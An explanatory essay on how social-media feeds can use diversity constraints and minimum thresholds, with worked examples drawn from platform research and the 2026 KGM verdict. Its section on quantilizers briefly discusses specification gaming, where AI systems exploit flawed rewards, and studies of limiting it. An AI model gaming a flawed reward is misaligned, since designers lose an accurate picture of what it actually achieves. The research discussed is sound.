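On 25 March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent in designing Instagram and YouTube. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman known in court as KGM or Kaley, had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at 11, and had developed depression and body dysmorphia. The jury awarded her $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, and held Meta responsible for 70%. TikTok and Snapchat had settled with her before the trial.

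ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) reports that in early June the judge, Carolyn Kuhl, rejected both companies' requests to overturn the verdict or hold a new trial. Meta filed a notice of appeal in July, and Google said YouTube planned to appeal too. The case was a test for about 2,000 others, so the appeals could affect far more than $6 million.

The jury had to decide whether Kaley's compulsive use was a "substantial factor" in her problems and whether defective design was to blame, as Michigan Public explains. It did not have to decide whether the companies had created those problems. The defence pointed to records of abuse at home and to a therapist who had never noted social media as a factor. A design can be a substantial factor in someone's illness alongside other causes, and it can harm one child without harming most users.

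The verdict is also weak evidence about ranking. US law largely protects platforms from liability for what their users post, so Kaley's lawyers concentrated on features such as infinite scroll, autoplay, constant notifications and beauty filters, all of which a strictly chronological feed could have. The internal documents shown at the trial are better evidence of the companies' aims than of what happened to the average child who joined. In one, Meta staff wrote that to "win big with teens" the company had to bring them in as "tweens".

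Small average effects are compatible with cases as serious as Kaley's. If leaving Instagram improved the mental health of 2% of users by two standard deviations and did nothing for the rest, the average improvement would be 0.04 standard deviations, almost exactly what the 2020 experiment found. The average would be the same if every user improved by 0.04, a barely noticeable amount. One court case can't distinguish between these possibilities, because lawyers choose test cases and plaintiffs aren't a random sample of Instagram users.

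## What do diversity constraints achieve?

A diversity constraint is a rule or score term that makes the items in a slate differ from one another. It is one of the oldest ways to improve a ranked feed without switching the ranking off. A varied slate can be better even for someone with no preference for variety, although engineers usually describe the constraint as a trade-off in which users accept slightly less relevant items in return for more variety.

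### The best items and the best slate

Ashkan, Kveton and colleagues (2014), in *DUM*, give an example with four films:

| Film | Genre | Chance of pleasing a user in the mood for that genre |
|---|---|---|
| *Inception* | Action | 0.8 |
| *Spider-Man 2* | Action | 0.7 |
| *Grown Ups 2* | Comedy | 0.5 |
| *The Sweep* | Comedy | 0.2 |

Suppose a user is equally likely to want an action film or a comedy, and the recommender doesn't know which. It has room for two films, and the two with the highest scores are both action films, *Inception* and *Spider-Man 2*. If the user watches the first film listed that fits their mood, this pair pleases them 40% of the time. *Spider-Man 2* adds nothing, because a user who wants action watches *Inception* and a user who wants comedy watches neither. Replacing *Spider-Man 2* with the comedy *Grown Ups 2* raises the figure to 65%.

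The action pair does better if a user who dislikes *Inception* can fall back on *Spider-Man 2*. If the user's opinions of the two films are independent, the pair then succeeds 94% of the time when the user wants action. The mixed pair is still better unless the user wants action more than 78% of the time. Mixing genres helps here only because the user's mood is uncertain.

Peng, Raghavan and colleagues (2023), in *Reconciling the accuracy-diversity trade-off in recommendations*, extend this reasoning to slates of any size. In their model the user wants one type of item, which is type t with probability p_t, and can use only the best few of the items shown. They borrow an example from the Netflix researcher Harald Steck, in which someone watches romance 70% of the time and action 30% of the time. Suppose films in the wanted genre have values that follow an exponential distribution with an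 average of 1, and all other films are worth nothing. A slate of ten then works out like this:

| Slate | Expected value of all ten films added up | Expected value of the best film |
|---|---|---|
| 10 romance | 7.0 | 2.05 |
| 7 romance, 3 action | 5.8 | 2.37 |
| 5 romance, 5 action | 5.0 | 2.28 |

A system that maximises the total value of the films it shows will show only romance. If the user will watch only one film that evening, the best split is seven romance films to every three others, which matches their usual mix. This is because each extra film of the same genre adds less value. If the user wants romance, the second romance film raises the expected value of the best one by 0.5, while the tenth raises it by only 0.1.

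Peng and colleagues show that in a large slate the ideal share of each type is often

$$r_t = \frac{p_t^{\gamma}}{\sum_i p_i^{\gamma}}$$

where γ depends on how the values vary. With exponential values γ is 1, which gives the 70/30 split. If every film has the same chance of satisfying a user who wants its genre, and no film can do more than satisfy, γ is 0 and each genre gets half the slate. With a power law that has a tail exponent of 2, γ is 2 and romance gets 84%, because one more film from the favourite genre might be extraordinary. Thick tails strengthened the case for exploring niche items, but here they weaken the case for variety.

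The type of item people are most likely to want shouldn't always get the most space. Supermarkets give more room to ice cream than to milk, although more people buy milk, because people are fussier about ice cream. Suppose any carton of milk satisfies 90% of the people who want milk, and any tub of ice cream satisfies 20% of those who want ice cream. In a very large shop, the model gives ice cream about ten times as much space as milk, regardless of how many people want each.

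This argument suits Netflix's homepage better than a short-video feed, where the user watches most of what appears. If people gained something from every item, the model's best slate would contain only their favourite type. But with values spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the same 70/30 tastes, the best split for a large slate stays almost constant until the user consumes about 40% of it. Peng and colleagues also leave out other reasons for variety, such as a dislike of repetition.

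### Caps, penalties and past tastes

The simplest constraint is a cap. The system picks the slate S with the highest total score, subject to

$$n_t(S) \le c_t \quad \text{for every } t$$

where n_t(S) is the number of items from author or topic t and c_t is the limit. In a 2020 post about Instagram, Meta recommended drawing candidates from different authors and mixing photos with videos. Caps are easy to explain and check, but they can be crude. If an author's third post is the best thing available, a cap of two excludes it even when the replacement is poor.

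A penalty is more flexible. Meta's *A new ranking framework for better notification quality on Instagram* (2025) gives the formula

$$\text{score}(c) = R(c) \prod_i \bigl(1 - w_i\, p_i(c)\bigr)$$

R(c) is the notification's predicted engagement. In the basic version, p_i(c) is 1 if the notification closely resembles a recent one in respect i, such as its author or the part of the app it comes from, and 0 otherwise. The weight w_i sets the size of the penalty. A notification that scores 0.30 but repeats both the author (w = 0.4) and the type (w = 0.2) of a recent one drops to 0.30 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.144, below a fresh notification with a score of 0.20. A repeat that started at 0.45 would still rank above the fresh one, with 0.216.

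Steck's own proposal was calibration, which matches the slate to the user's past mix, so that r_t(S) = p_t. A system can require an exact match or penalise departures from it. But the past mix may be partly an accident. Meta's 2020 post illustrates this with an urn holding one red marble for action films and one grey marble for comedies. The user draws a marble at random, watches a film of that genre, and puts the marble back with another of the same colour. Meta's engineers write that one colour eventually dominates heavily, but this overstates the effect. The long-run share of red is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, so one genre ends up with more than 90% in a fifth of cases. Still, a person who began with no preference can easily acquire a lopsided history, and a calibrated recommender would preserve it.

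### Measuring how alike two items are

Categories are blunt, since two cooking videos may be near copies or have little in common besides food. Many systems therefore compare embeddings. Maximal marginal relevance, which Jaime Carbonell and Jade Goldstein introduced in 1998 for search results and text summaries, builds a slate one item at a time. At each step it adds the item i with the highest value of

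$$\lambda\, q_i - (1-\lambda) \max_{j \in S} s_{ij}$$

Here q_i is the item's score, s_ij is its similarity to an item j already in the slate, and λ sets the balance between score and similarity. Suppose the slate starts with an item that scores 0.9. One candidate, a near-duplicate, scores 0.85 and has a similarity of 0.9 to it, while another scores 0.6 and has a similarity of 0.1. With λ at 0.5, the near-duplicate gets −0.025 and the different item gets 0.25. The near-duplicate is chosen only if λ is above about 0.76. Someone at the company has to choose λ, just as someone has to choose the weights on likes and replies.

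A determinantal point process scores the whole slate at once. It gives each possible slate A a probability proportional to a determinant:

$$P(A) \propto \det(L_A), \qquad L_{ij} = q_i\, q_j\, s_{ij}, \qquad s_{ii} = 1$$

For two items the determinant is q₁²q₂²(1−s²). The same candidates give these results:

| Pair | Similarity | Calculation | Determinant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.85 | 0.9 | 0.81 × 0.7225 × 0.19 | 0.11 |
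| 0.9 and 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.81 × 0.36 × 0.99 | 0.29 |

The system chooses the second pair, although its scores add up to less. If we draw each item as an arrow whose length is its score and whose direction is its subject, the determinant is the squared area of the parallelogram that two arrows span. Long arrows that point in almost the same direction span little area, so two high-scoring items on nearly the same subject have a small determinant.

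With three items, the determinant measures the volume spanned by their arrows, so the determinantal method can make a different choice from maximal marginal relevance. Suppose a slate has a cooking video and an unrelated comedy sketch, and the next candidate is a comic cooking video exactly halfway between them. Its similarity to each is 0.71, so maximal marginal relevance applies a moderate penalty. The determinantal method rejects the candidate whatever its score, because the three arrows lie in one plane and their volume is zero.

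Checking every slate is impossible, because there are about 250 billion billion ways to choose 10 items from 500. Systems that use determinants therefore usually add one item at a time too. Even so, the calculation is heavy for a live feed, and in early 2025 Pinterest replaced it with sliding spectrum decomposition, a method from Huang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Sliding Spectrum Decomposition for Diversified Recommendation*. Pinterest's version looks only at a window of nearby places in the feed, finds the main themes there, and gives each candidate i at position t an adjusted score:

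$$U_i(t) = f(r_i) - \beta \sum_k w_k(t)\, \bigl(u_k^{(t)}[i]\bigr)^2$$

The first term rises with the item's relevance r_i. In the second term, u_k[i] measures how strongly the item belongs to theme k, w_k grows as that theme gets more exposure, and β sets the term's strength. After a user scrolls past several white kitchens, the next one therefore appears lower down. Pinterest had relied mainly on categories and on links between its posts, called Pins, but because this method needs less computation, it could also compare their images and text.

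### Results on live platforms

*Practical Diversified Recommendations on YouTube with Determinantal Point Processes* (Wilhelm, Ramanathan and Gillenwater, 2018) reported substantial short- and long-term gains in engagement when YouTube tested the method. *CAViaR* (2023) describes a model for Facebook's video service that estimated how much a lack of variety reduced engagement with each item and adjusted the item's score accordingly. In an A/B test, engagement rose by 1.7% and daily users by 1.5%.

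A later YouTube system tries to vary the purposes a page serves. Wang, Soldo and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Item Dissimilarities*, estimate whether a visitor wants a channel they have never watched or a familiar one. The system fills the page from the top. After each choice it supposes that the user rejected the video, and updates its estimate by Bayes' theorem. For example, it might start with a 60% chance that the user wants a new channel, and place a video that would satisfy half of such users. If the user rejected that video, the chance would fall to

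$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.5}{0.6 \times 0.5 + 0.4} \approx 0.43$$

so a familiar channel has the advantage for the next place.

In a live experiment, the method raised YouTube's daily users by 0.05% and a company measure called "overall user enjoyment" by 0.09%. These effects are small, but 0.05% of a billion daily users is 500,000 people. Wang and colleagues also varied the strength of diversification. As they increased it, users watched a wider range of topics and the average relevance of the recommendations fell. The number of daily users peaked at a middle setting.

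Feeds can become less repetitive without becoming broader. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Full-stage Diversified Recommendation*, tested several methods on a short-video platform with over 100 million daily users. One was sliding spectrum decomposition. Another divided each video's predicted score by the average for its category. If film clips average 0.4 and craft videos average 0.2, a craft video with 0.3 gets 1.5 and outranks a film clip with 0.5, which gets 1.25. When the platform applied them at its main ranking stage, the two methods changed these measures:

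| Measure | Sliding spectrum decomposition | Dividing by the category average |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition among consecutive videos | −4.6% | −3.3% |
| Categories seen over the whole test | −0.18% | +3.4% |
| Likes | +0.73% | +0.42% |
| Comments | −0.82% | −0.43% |
| Average time on the platform | +0.02% | +0.14% |

Sliding spectrum decomposition did more to break up runs of similar videos, but its users saw slightly fewer categories over the whole test than the control group. It mostly reordered videos they would have seen anyway. A company could truthfully advertise such a feed as more diverse even though it didn't show users a wider range of categories.

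These tests lasted between 3 and 13 days, which may be too short. In April 2026 He, He and colleagues at Pinterest described what happened when the company removed the diversity step from its home feed. Users saved more Pins on the first day, but the effect turned negative by the second week, and sessions grew shorter. Removing the determinantal point process cut a measure of time spent by more than 2% after the first week. A three-day test might have persuaded Pinterest to drop diversity permanently. He and colleagues also point to the feedback loop between narrow feeds and narrow data. They say the 2025 replacement improved the balance between engagement and variety, but they don't give figures.

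Meta doesn't give figures for Instagram's notifications either. It says only that the new formula led to significantly fewer notifications and a higher click rate. The rate may have risen partly because Instagram sent fewer notifications that people would have ignored. If someone gets ten notifications and opens two, the rate is 20%, and dropping four of the ignored ones raises it to 33% with no extra clicks. Fewer interruptions may still be a benefit in themselves.

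### Adjusting variety to the person

People differ in how much variety they want. Some YouTube users were consistently keener to explore than others. YouTube's estimates of a user's wish to explore varied during the day but stayed fairly steady from one day to the next. People in the middle of a long session were more likely to try new channels, perhaps because they had caught up with their regular ones.

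Réda, Rigaux and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Quality-Diversity Trade-offs for Large-Scale Batch Recommendation*, propose learning the balance from each user's reactions. They add a weight λ to the determinantal method, where 1 means that only quality counts and 0 means that only diversity does. If a slate gets feedback y₁, y₂ and so on, its score is

$$4\lambda \sum_i \ln y_i + 2(1-\lambda) \ln D$$

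where D measures how much the items differ from one another and from the user's history. After every slate, a learning algorithm moves λ in the direction that would have raised the score.

Réda and colleagues tested this on existing data, with one user from each of three datasets and λ starting at 0.5. For the user of a film-rating site, λ rose to 1.00, so the system stopped diversifying. The average predicted rating of its recommendations rose by 2.5%, and variety among the well-rated films fell by 1.3%.

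The rating scale could explain this result even if the user wanted variety. Logarithms are negative for numbers below 1 and positive for numbers above 1, so a user who rates everything 0.6 out of 1 tends to push λ down, while a user who expresses the same opinion as 3 out of 5 pushes it up. The published results fit this pattern. In the two tests with feedback between 0 and 1, λ fell to 0.18 and 0.35. In the four tests with larger numbers, three of which added noise to the feedback, it rose to between 0.73 and 1.00. Adjusting variety to the person is a sensible aim, but this method would need a common scale, and then a trial with people who can react to what they see.

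### Does variety make people better off?

The live tests mostly measured engagement and retention. YouTube's "enjoyment" measure is closer to welfare because it includes survey answers, but it also includes time spent and checks on content quality. Wang and colleagues keep the details vague for business reasons, so an outsider can't tell whether people enjoyed themselves more or just watched longer. Li and colleagues planned to ask users about diversity in future work. Ashkan and colleagues did ask people to judge lists of films, and their method did well, but they compared it with other ways of balancing scores and diversity.

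In the two-system model of Kleinberg and colleagues, variety could lengthen a visit by holding the user's considered interest for longer, or by making the feed harder to stop watching because something new is always coming. A rise in viewing time is consistent with either. A rise in daily users is better evidence of a benefit, although people can also return out of habit. If rapid changes of subject in short videos impair memory, as Chiossi and colleagues suspect, more variety could impair it further.

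Organisations with other goals can use the same mathematics. Ibrahim, Bederina and colleagues (2025), in *Diversified recommendations of cultural activities with personalized determinantal point processes*, applied it at France's pass Culture, a public scheme that gives young people credit for cultural goods and activities such as books and concerts. They wanted to broaden users' cultural habits without harming the service's main business metrics.

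Variety probably matters most to welfare when repetition itself does the damage. The TikTok safeguard that did not apply to Chase Nasca's account was meant to prevent such repetition. In mid-2025 Pinterest introduced a similar "soft spacing" penalty for Pins with a raised quality risk. A flagged Pin at position t loses points in proportion to

$$\sum_{d=1}^{w} \frac{1}{d}\, F_{t-d}$$

where F is 1 if the Pin d places earlier was also flagged and 0 if it wasn't, and w is the length of the window. With flagged Pins one and three places earlier, the sum is 1 + 1/3, or about 1.33.

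Spacing out flagged Pins prevents clusters but doesn't limit the total. If the penalty applies within a window of ten places, a feed with a flagged Pin in every eleventh place incurs no penalty. Someone who scrolls past 1,000 Pins a day would still see about 90 flagged ones, so spacing offers little protection against harm that builds up over weeks.

### The limits of a diversity score

A diversity score is itself a proxy, and a company can over-optimise it. Réda and colleagues note that researchers have no agreed measure of the balance between quality and diversity. Wilhelm and colleagues warn that a model of diversity makes recommendations worse if it doesn't match what users perceive as different. Ten furious posts about ten subjects would score highly for topic diversity, but readers would find them much the same.

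Most diversity scores also ignore the order of the items and the possibility that the user will leave. *Sequential Diversification with Provable Guarantees* (Wang, Tu and Gionis, 2024) gives an example with three items. Two are fairly alike, with a distance of 0.3 between them. The third is at a distance of 1 from both, but the user always rejects it and quits. A standard score adds the distances and gives the list 2.3 in any order, and 2 of that comes from the item the user rejects. If only accepted items count, the list scores 0.3 when the unwanted item comes last and zero otherwise.

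Diversification can't make up for poor candidates, either. If the highest-scoring items are a scam, a feud and a false rumour, a system that values variety may show one of each. It can also reach too far down the list. In the determinantal example, the system would prefer a different item with a score of only 0.38 to the near-duplicate with 0.85. (Minimum thresholds, the subject of the next section, are meant to prevent this.)

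Some users want to explore one topic in depth. A person learning the guitar may want ten lessons in a row, and a patient with a new diagnosis may want to read about nothing else for a week. Li and colleagues found that people often watched less when consecutive videos were extremely repetitive, but that very high variety sometimes reduced watching too. Breaking up a run of similar items annoys someone who is studying a topic, although it helps someone who is stuck on one, and the two users' viewing data may look the same until the system intervenes.

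A company that adopts diversity because it raises engagement has little reason to keep it when it doesn't. Engagement and variety can conflict, as *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* found for Spotify's podcasts. YouTube reported its main results at the strength of diversification that gave the most daily users, which may not be the strength users would choose on reflection. In 2020, Meta advised mixing photos and videos only if this didn't hurt its overall measures, which included user research as well as engagement. When Pinterest removed its diversity step, saves rose at first, but the rise reversed within two weeks. If it had lasted, engagement would have been a reason to leave the step out, even if users had been happier with the varied feed.

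## What do minimum thresholds achieve?

Variety does not help users if every item on offer is bad. A feasibility threshold, or floor, is a minimum level on some measure that an item or slate must reach before the system may choose it. Designers can set a floor on quality and show the most engaging items that pass. They can also set a floor on engagement and choose among the items that pass by some other criterion, such as quality.

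Here is an invented catalogue of six posts. "Quality" is a score that stands in for how much good a post does its reader.

| Post | Engagement | Quality | Topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.30 | t1 |
| B | 0.85 | 0.65 | t1 |
| C | 0.80 | 0.70 | t1 |
| D | 0.75 | 0.75 | t1 |
| E | 0.60 | 0.80 | t2 |
| F | 0.50 | 0.60 | t3 |

If the feed has three places, different rules fill them like this:

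| Rule | Posts shown | Total engagement | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest engagement | A, B, C | 2.55 | 0.55 |
| Quality of at least 0.60, then highest engagement | B, C, D | 2.40 | 0.70 |
| One post per topic, then highest engagement | A, E, F | 2.00 | 0.57 |
| Quality floor and topic rule together | B, E, F | 1.95 | 0.68 |
| Engagement of at least 0.60, then highest quality | C, D, E | 2.15 | 0.75 |

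The quality floor removes A, the poor post, but leaves three posts on the same topic. The topic rule ends the repetition but keeps A. Both rules are needed to fix both faults, and together they reduce engagement by 24%. Most of that loss comes from requiring variety, since the floor alone reduces engagement by only 6%. A floor reduces engagement only slightly whenever decent posts are nearly as engaging as the poor ones they replace.

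With the floor on engagement, A passes easily but loses on quality. The system no longer maximises engagement, so it avoids the extreme scores where a proxy with thick-tailed errors is least reliable. But it now maximises the quality score, which has errors too.

### Good enough

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), the economist Herbert Simon argued that people facing complex choices can't work out which option is best, so they look for one that meets an "aspiration level". For example, someone selling a house might decide to accept any offer above $15,000. Simon soon named this behaviour "satisficing", a blend of "satisfy" and "suffice".

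Many choices involve several values with no common scale. A person comparing jobs may care about salary, climate and prestige. In Simon's rule, an option is satisfactory if

$$V_i \ge k_i \quad \text{for every } i$$

where V_i is how well the option does on value i and k_i is the minimum for that value. The job-hunter never has to decide how much prestige would make up for bad weather. Simon thought this was the rule's main advantage, because people generally don't have a set of weights for comparing such things. Platforms are in much the same position, since nobody knows how many likes make up for an hour of lost sleep.

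Simon's house seller takes the first acceptable offer. A recommender has already scored hundreds of candidates, so it needs a further rule for choosing among those that pass. Engineers have used one since the 1970s, called the ε-constraint method. Mavrotas and Florios (2013), in *An improved version of the augmented epsilon-constraint method (AUGMECON2)*, build on its basic form, which is

$$\max_x f_1(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad f_j(x) \ge e_j, \quad j = 2, \dots, p$$

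For a feed, f₁ could be engagement, and the other functions could include quality and variety. Re-solving the problem with different minimums shows how much each one reduces engagement. If the feed has room for one post, a minimum quality of 0.60 selects B, 0.70 selects C, 0.75 selects D and 0.80 selects E. Post F is never chosen because B scores higher on both engagement and quality.

Minimum thresholds have long been available to recommender designers. *A survey on multi-objective recommender systems* (Jannach and Abdollahpouri, 2023) reports that in 2008 Zhang and Hurley set out three options for diversity: maximise variety while keeping relevance above a minimum, maximise relevance while keeping variety above a minimum, or maximise a weighted sum of the two.

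### How a floor differs from a weighted sum

If the platform scores each post by its engagement plus half its quality, B gets 1.175, C gets 1.15, D gets 1.125 and A gets 1.05. The feed then shows B, C and D, as it does with the floor. Any weight on quality between about 0.33 and 1.67 gives the same result.

If A's author finds a more provocative headline and its engagement rises to 0.98, A scores 1.13 under the weighted score and displaces D. With the floor, A stays out however engaging it is. A weighted score lets high engagement make up for low quality, and real engagement scores can make up for a lot because they put very large weights on some actions.

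Weighted sums can also miss good compromises. For a feed with one place, no weight makes C the outright winner. If the weight on quality is below 1, A or B wins. If it is above 1, D or E wins, and at exactly 1, B, C and D tie. If C's quality were 0.69, it couldn't even tie, although a designer might well prefer it to both B and D. A quality floor of 0.69 would select it. This is why Mavrotas and Florios think the ε-constraint method has an advantage when the choices are separate items rather than points on a continuous scale.

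Floors are also crude because they ignore how far a post is above or below the threshold. With a floor of 0.60, posts with quality of 0.60 and 0.99 count as equals, while a post at 0.59 is rejected. A designer who knew the right exchange rate between engagement and quality would do better with a weighted sum. The case for a floor is strongest where nobody knows that rate, or where no amount of engagement could justify the harm.

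The effect of a floor also depends on whether it applies to each post or to the slate's average. The slate of A, B and C passes a floor of 0.55 on average quality because B and C raise the average to 0.55, but the same floor on each post would exclude A. A floor on the average is therefore almost useless against rare but serious harms.

### Choosing at random from the best

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a version of satisficing for AI systems whose goals don't capture everything their designers want. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises it. Her "quantilizer" starts from a base distribution, a way of choosing options at random that people have reason to think is fairly safe. It ranks the options by the proxy, keeps the top fraction q of the distribution, and picks an option from that fraction at random.

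Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, states the property that makes this useful. If the base distribution D picks option a with probability D(a), the quantilizer picks it with probability

$$Q_q(a) \le \frac{D(a)}{q}$$

No option becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before. If c(a) is the harm that option a does, and is never negative, then the expected harm obeys the same limit:

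$$\mathbb{E}_{Q_q}[c] \le \frac{1}{q}\, \mathbb{E}_D[c]$$

Suppose that one post in 1,000 in the base distribution does serious harm. With q at 0.1, at most one in 100 of the posts shown will be harmful. With q at 0.01, the limit rises to one in ten, and at 0.001 it gives no protection. In the worst case, the harmful post is also the most engaging. A system that always showed the most engaging of the 1,000 posts would then show it every time, while the quantilizer with q at 0.1 would show it once in 100 draws.

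How much engagement the quantilizer gives up depends on the tail of the scores. If predicted engagement is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the top tenth averages 0.95, so the quantilizer gets nearly as much as maximising would. If predicted engagement follows an exponential distribution with an average of 1, the top tenth averages 3.3, while the best of 1,000 posts averages 7.5. In that case, the quantilizer is still the safer method, but it loses more than half the engagement that maximising would get.

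For a feed, the base distribution could be a random draw from recent posts by accounts the user follows, or from items that human editors have approved. But followed accounts include those that ranking helped the user to find, and editors can't read everything. A random draw from all uploads would be easy to produce, but few people would trust it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) raises the same questions in general terms: where trusted distributions come from, and how anyone would estimate their error. It also notes that lowering q seems to improve performance until the method fails, possibly without warning.

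The limit applies to each draw, so exposure to harmful posts grows with the number of posts a person sees. In the example, someone who scrolls past 200 posts a day would on average see a harmful one every five days under the base distribution, and up to two a day with q at 0.1. If the harm comes from repeated exposure, as it may have for Chase Nasca, adding up the harm of each post separately understates it. MIRI also reports Taylor's finding that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, and a feed makes the same kind of choice hundreds of times a day.

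Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with flawed rewards, including one that rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward. In all three, quantilizers did better than systems that maximised the flawed reward, but in two, a system that imitated the human demonstrations did somewhat better than the quantilizers. The guarantee also covers only proxies that overstate an option's value. Where engagement understates that value, as with a documentary that few people click on but some love, Carey shows that either imitation or maximisation has a better guarantee than a quantilizer. No platform appears to have published a test of a quantilizer on a live feed.

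### Floors on live platforms

The most familiar minimum thresholds are rules about what a platform may recommend. TikTok and Instagram, for example, publish standards that a post must meet before the app will recommend it widely, though posts that don't meet them can still stay online.

The closest evidence on what minimum thresholds do comes from demotions, which lower a post's score without excluding it. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) collects the public evidence, following a workshop with staff from seven large platforms. Facebook kept a random group of users on a ranking that lacked some quality terms, the most important of which demoted clickbait and pages stuffed with advertisements. After a month, these users were more active than others by most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts, but after two years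 they were less active. When YouTube demoted videos it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and risen above that of a comparison group.

Both cases suggest that quality terms can eventually make up for the engagement they lose at first. Cunningham and colleagues say that the experiments companies use to decide on a launch typically run for one or two weeks. At Facebook, a test of that length would probably have favoured removing the quality terms. A strict floor might reduce engagement more at first than a demotion would, because the platform loses all the engagement from the posts it excludes. Both results are about activity and don't show whether users were better off.

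YouTube also uses floors on averages. Chang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ACT*, describe a method that keeps the ranking formula as a weighted sum but chooses the weights to satisfy minimums:

$$\min_W \lVert W \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad S_i(W) \ge \epsilon_i \quad \text{for every } i$$

S_i is a secondary measure, such as likes per video shown, and ε_i is its minimum. W is the set of extra weights, so the method searches for the smallest change to the ranking that meets every minimum.

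To predict the effect of a set of weights without a new experiment, YouTube shows a small fraction of visitors random pairs of videos in prominent places and records how they respond. For each possible set of weights, it then works out which video in each pair would have ranked higher and averages the measure over those winners. Suppose the pairs are A and B, A and D, and C and E from the invented catalogue:

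| Weight on quality | Winners | Average quality of winners |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A, A, C | 0.43 |
| 0.2 | B, A, C | 0.55 |
| 0.4 | B, D, C | 0.70 |

If the minimum is 0.50, the method chooses a weight of 0.2. The average passes, but A still beats D.

To test the method, Chang and colleagues altered YouTube's ranking model in a way they knew would lower one of the secondary measures, a property of the videos. The measure fell by 13.40% with the old fixed weight and by 2.25% with the automatically chosen one. The method therefore prevented most of the drop, but what remained was still larger than the roughly 0.8% change caused by routine retraining. YouTube has launched the method for several measures and recalculates the weights regularly, for example daily. The paper doesn't name the measures or report any effect on users' welfare, so outsiders can't tell whether these minimum thresholds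 protect viewers.

### Guardrails on new versions

The guardrails that companies apply to A/B tests are minimum thresholds for changes to the system. Suppose a company will accept a fall in satisfaction of up to 0.5%, and a test estimates a fall of 0.1%, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 0.7% to a rise of 0.5%. The test has found no statistically significant harm, but it was too small to rule out a loss beyond the limit. The change would therefore fail a "non-inferiority" test, which requires the data to show that the loss is smaller than the limit.

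A larger test might estimate a fall of 0.3%, with an interval from 0.2% to 0.4%. The change would pass even though satisfaction almost certainly fell. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (2024) recommends testing for deterioration as well as for non-inferiority, partly to expose limits that are too generous.

Guardrails protect whatever the company chooses to measure, which may not include its users' welfare. *UGR* (2026) describes a test of a new ranking model at the Chinese shopping site Taobao, in which transactions rose by 3.29%. The reported guardrails concern advertising, and one advertising measure fell by 0.93%, which was within the limit. *PAIR* (2026) describes a test at LinkedIn whose guardrails checked that the new system hadn't introduced technical problems in serving recommendations. These checks are sensible, but passing them doesn't show whether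 users benefited.

Companies can also make exceptions to minimum thresholds. *AgentX* (2026) describes a system at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, in which AI agents propose changes to the recommender, write the code and run the A/B tests. Severe deterioration in a guardrail measure blocks a launch, but a change that causes moderate deterioration goes to review and can still be approved if its benefits are large enough. Kuaishou also combines several business objectives into one score, so that a fall in a single guardrail measure doesn't automatically count as a failure.

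This leniency exists because the measures are noisy, which is a fair reason. If a company watches 20 independent measures and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, a harmless change will set off at least one alarm 64% of the time. But if a large enough gain can override a guardrail, the guardrail becomes part of a weighted sum again, except in the most severe cases. Engagement gains can then offset harm, which the minimum threshold was meant to prevent. As agents propose more changes, reviewers will also have less time for each exception.

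### What gets past a floor

A minimum quality threshold applies to a quality score, usually one that a machine-learning classifier predicts. Suppose 100 of 1,000 candidate posts are harmful, and a classifier catches 90% of those but also rejects 5% of the good posts. It removes 90 harmful posts and 45 good ones, so a third of the posts it removes are good. Of the 865 posts that remain, only ten, or about 1.2%, are harmful. But the system still ranks the remaining posts by engagement, so if those ten are the most engaging, they fill all the places in a ten-post feed.

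In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg wrote that as content gets close to the line of what Facebook allows, "people will engage with it more on average", even when they say afterwards that they don't like it. If so, an engagement ranker will favour the posts just above the line, wherever the platform draws it. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an analysis of the posts and links that Facebook listed as its most viewed in 2021 and 2022. Between 60% and 80% failed basic quality checks, for example because the account behind them was anonymous or the content was copied.

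Creators will aim for the floor too. In the contest modelled by Immorlica and colleagues, creators with free tricks used as many as the user would tolerate, so the user's willingness to stay was in effect a floor, at a utility of zero. Suppose the platform could measure utility perfectly and set a higher one. With the same numbers as before, the contest works out like this:

| Floor on utility | Utility of the item shown | Chance that nothing passes | Average utility |
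|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0% | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0% | 1 |
| 1.33 | 1.33 | 11% | 1.19 |
| 1.67 | 1.67 | 44% | 0.93 |
| 2 | none | 100% | 0 |

The user gets exactly the minimum utility, because a creator whose item exceeds it can add another trick. Raising the threshold still helps a great deal at first. An item made with no effort or tricks has a utility of 1, so a threshold above 1 forces creators to invest in quality, and some decide that competing isn't worth it. The best threshold in this example is about 1.33. Ranking by quality would be better for the user, giving 1.67 on average, if the platform can measure quality well enough to rank by it.

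### Where to put the floor

Jannach and Abdollahpouri observe that for most of these methods, the main open question is how to find the right threshold in practice. A quality score of 0.60 means little by itself. A limit on how often people see something they don't want is easier to understand. In *You Don't Bring Me Flowers*, De Toni, Purificato and colleagues (2025) show how to turn such a limit into a cut-off.

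Someone first chooses α, the largest acceptable share of unwanted recommendations. The system then takes n past users who are not part of its training data and calculates, for each possible cut-off λ, the average share R̂(λ) of recommendations that these users would have flagged. It picks the lowest cut-off for which

$$\frac{n}{n+1}\, \hat{R}(\lambda) + \frac{1}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

If the limit α is 1% and there are 999 past users, the unwanted share measured among them has to be about 0.9% or less. With only 99 past users it has to be zero, because a small sample is more affected by chance. The expected share for new users will then be at most α, provided that they resemble the past users and that a higher cut-off never increases the unwanted share.

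The guarantee covers what people flag, which is only part of what they don't want. In the Kuaishou data that De Toni and colleagues used, only about 29% of users gave any negative feedback in a month, and 60% of those users flagged fewer than one video in 1,000. Many people scroll past unwanted videos without flagging them. Watching time didn't help to identify these videos, because people watched similar proportions of the videos they flagged and the ones they didn't.

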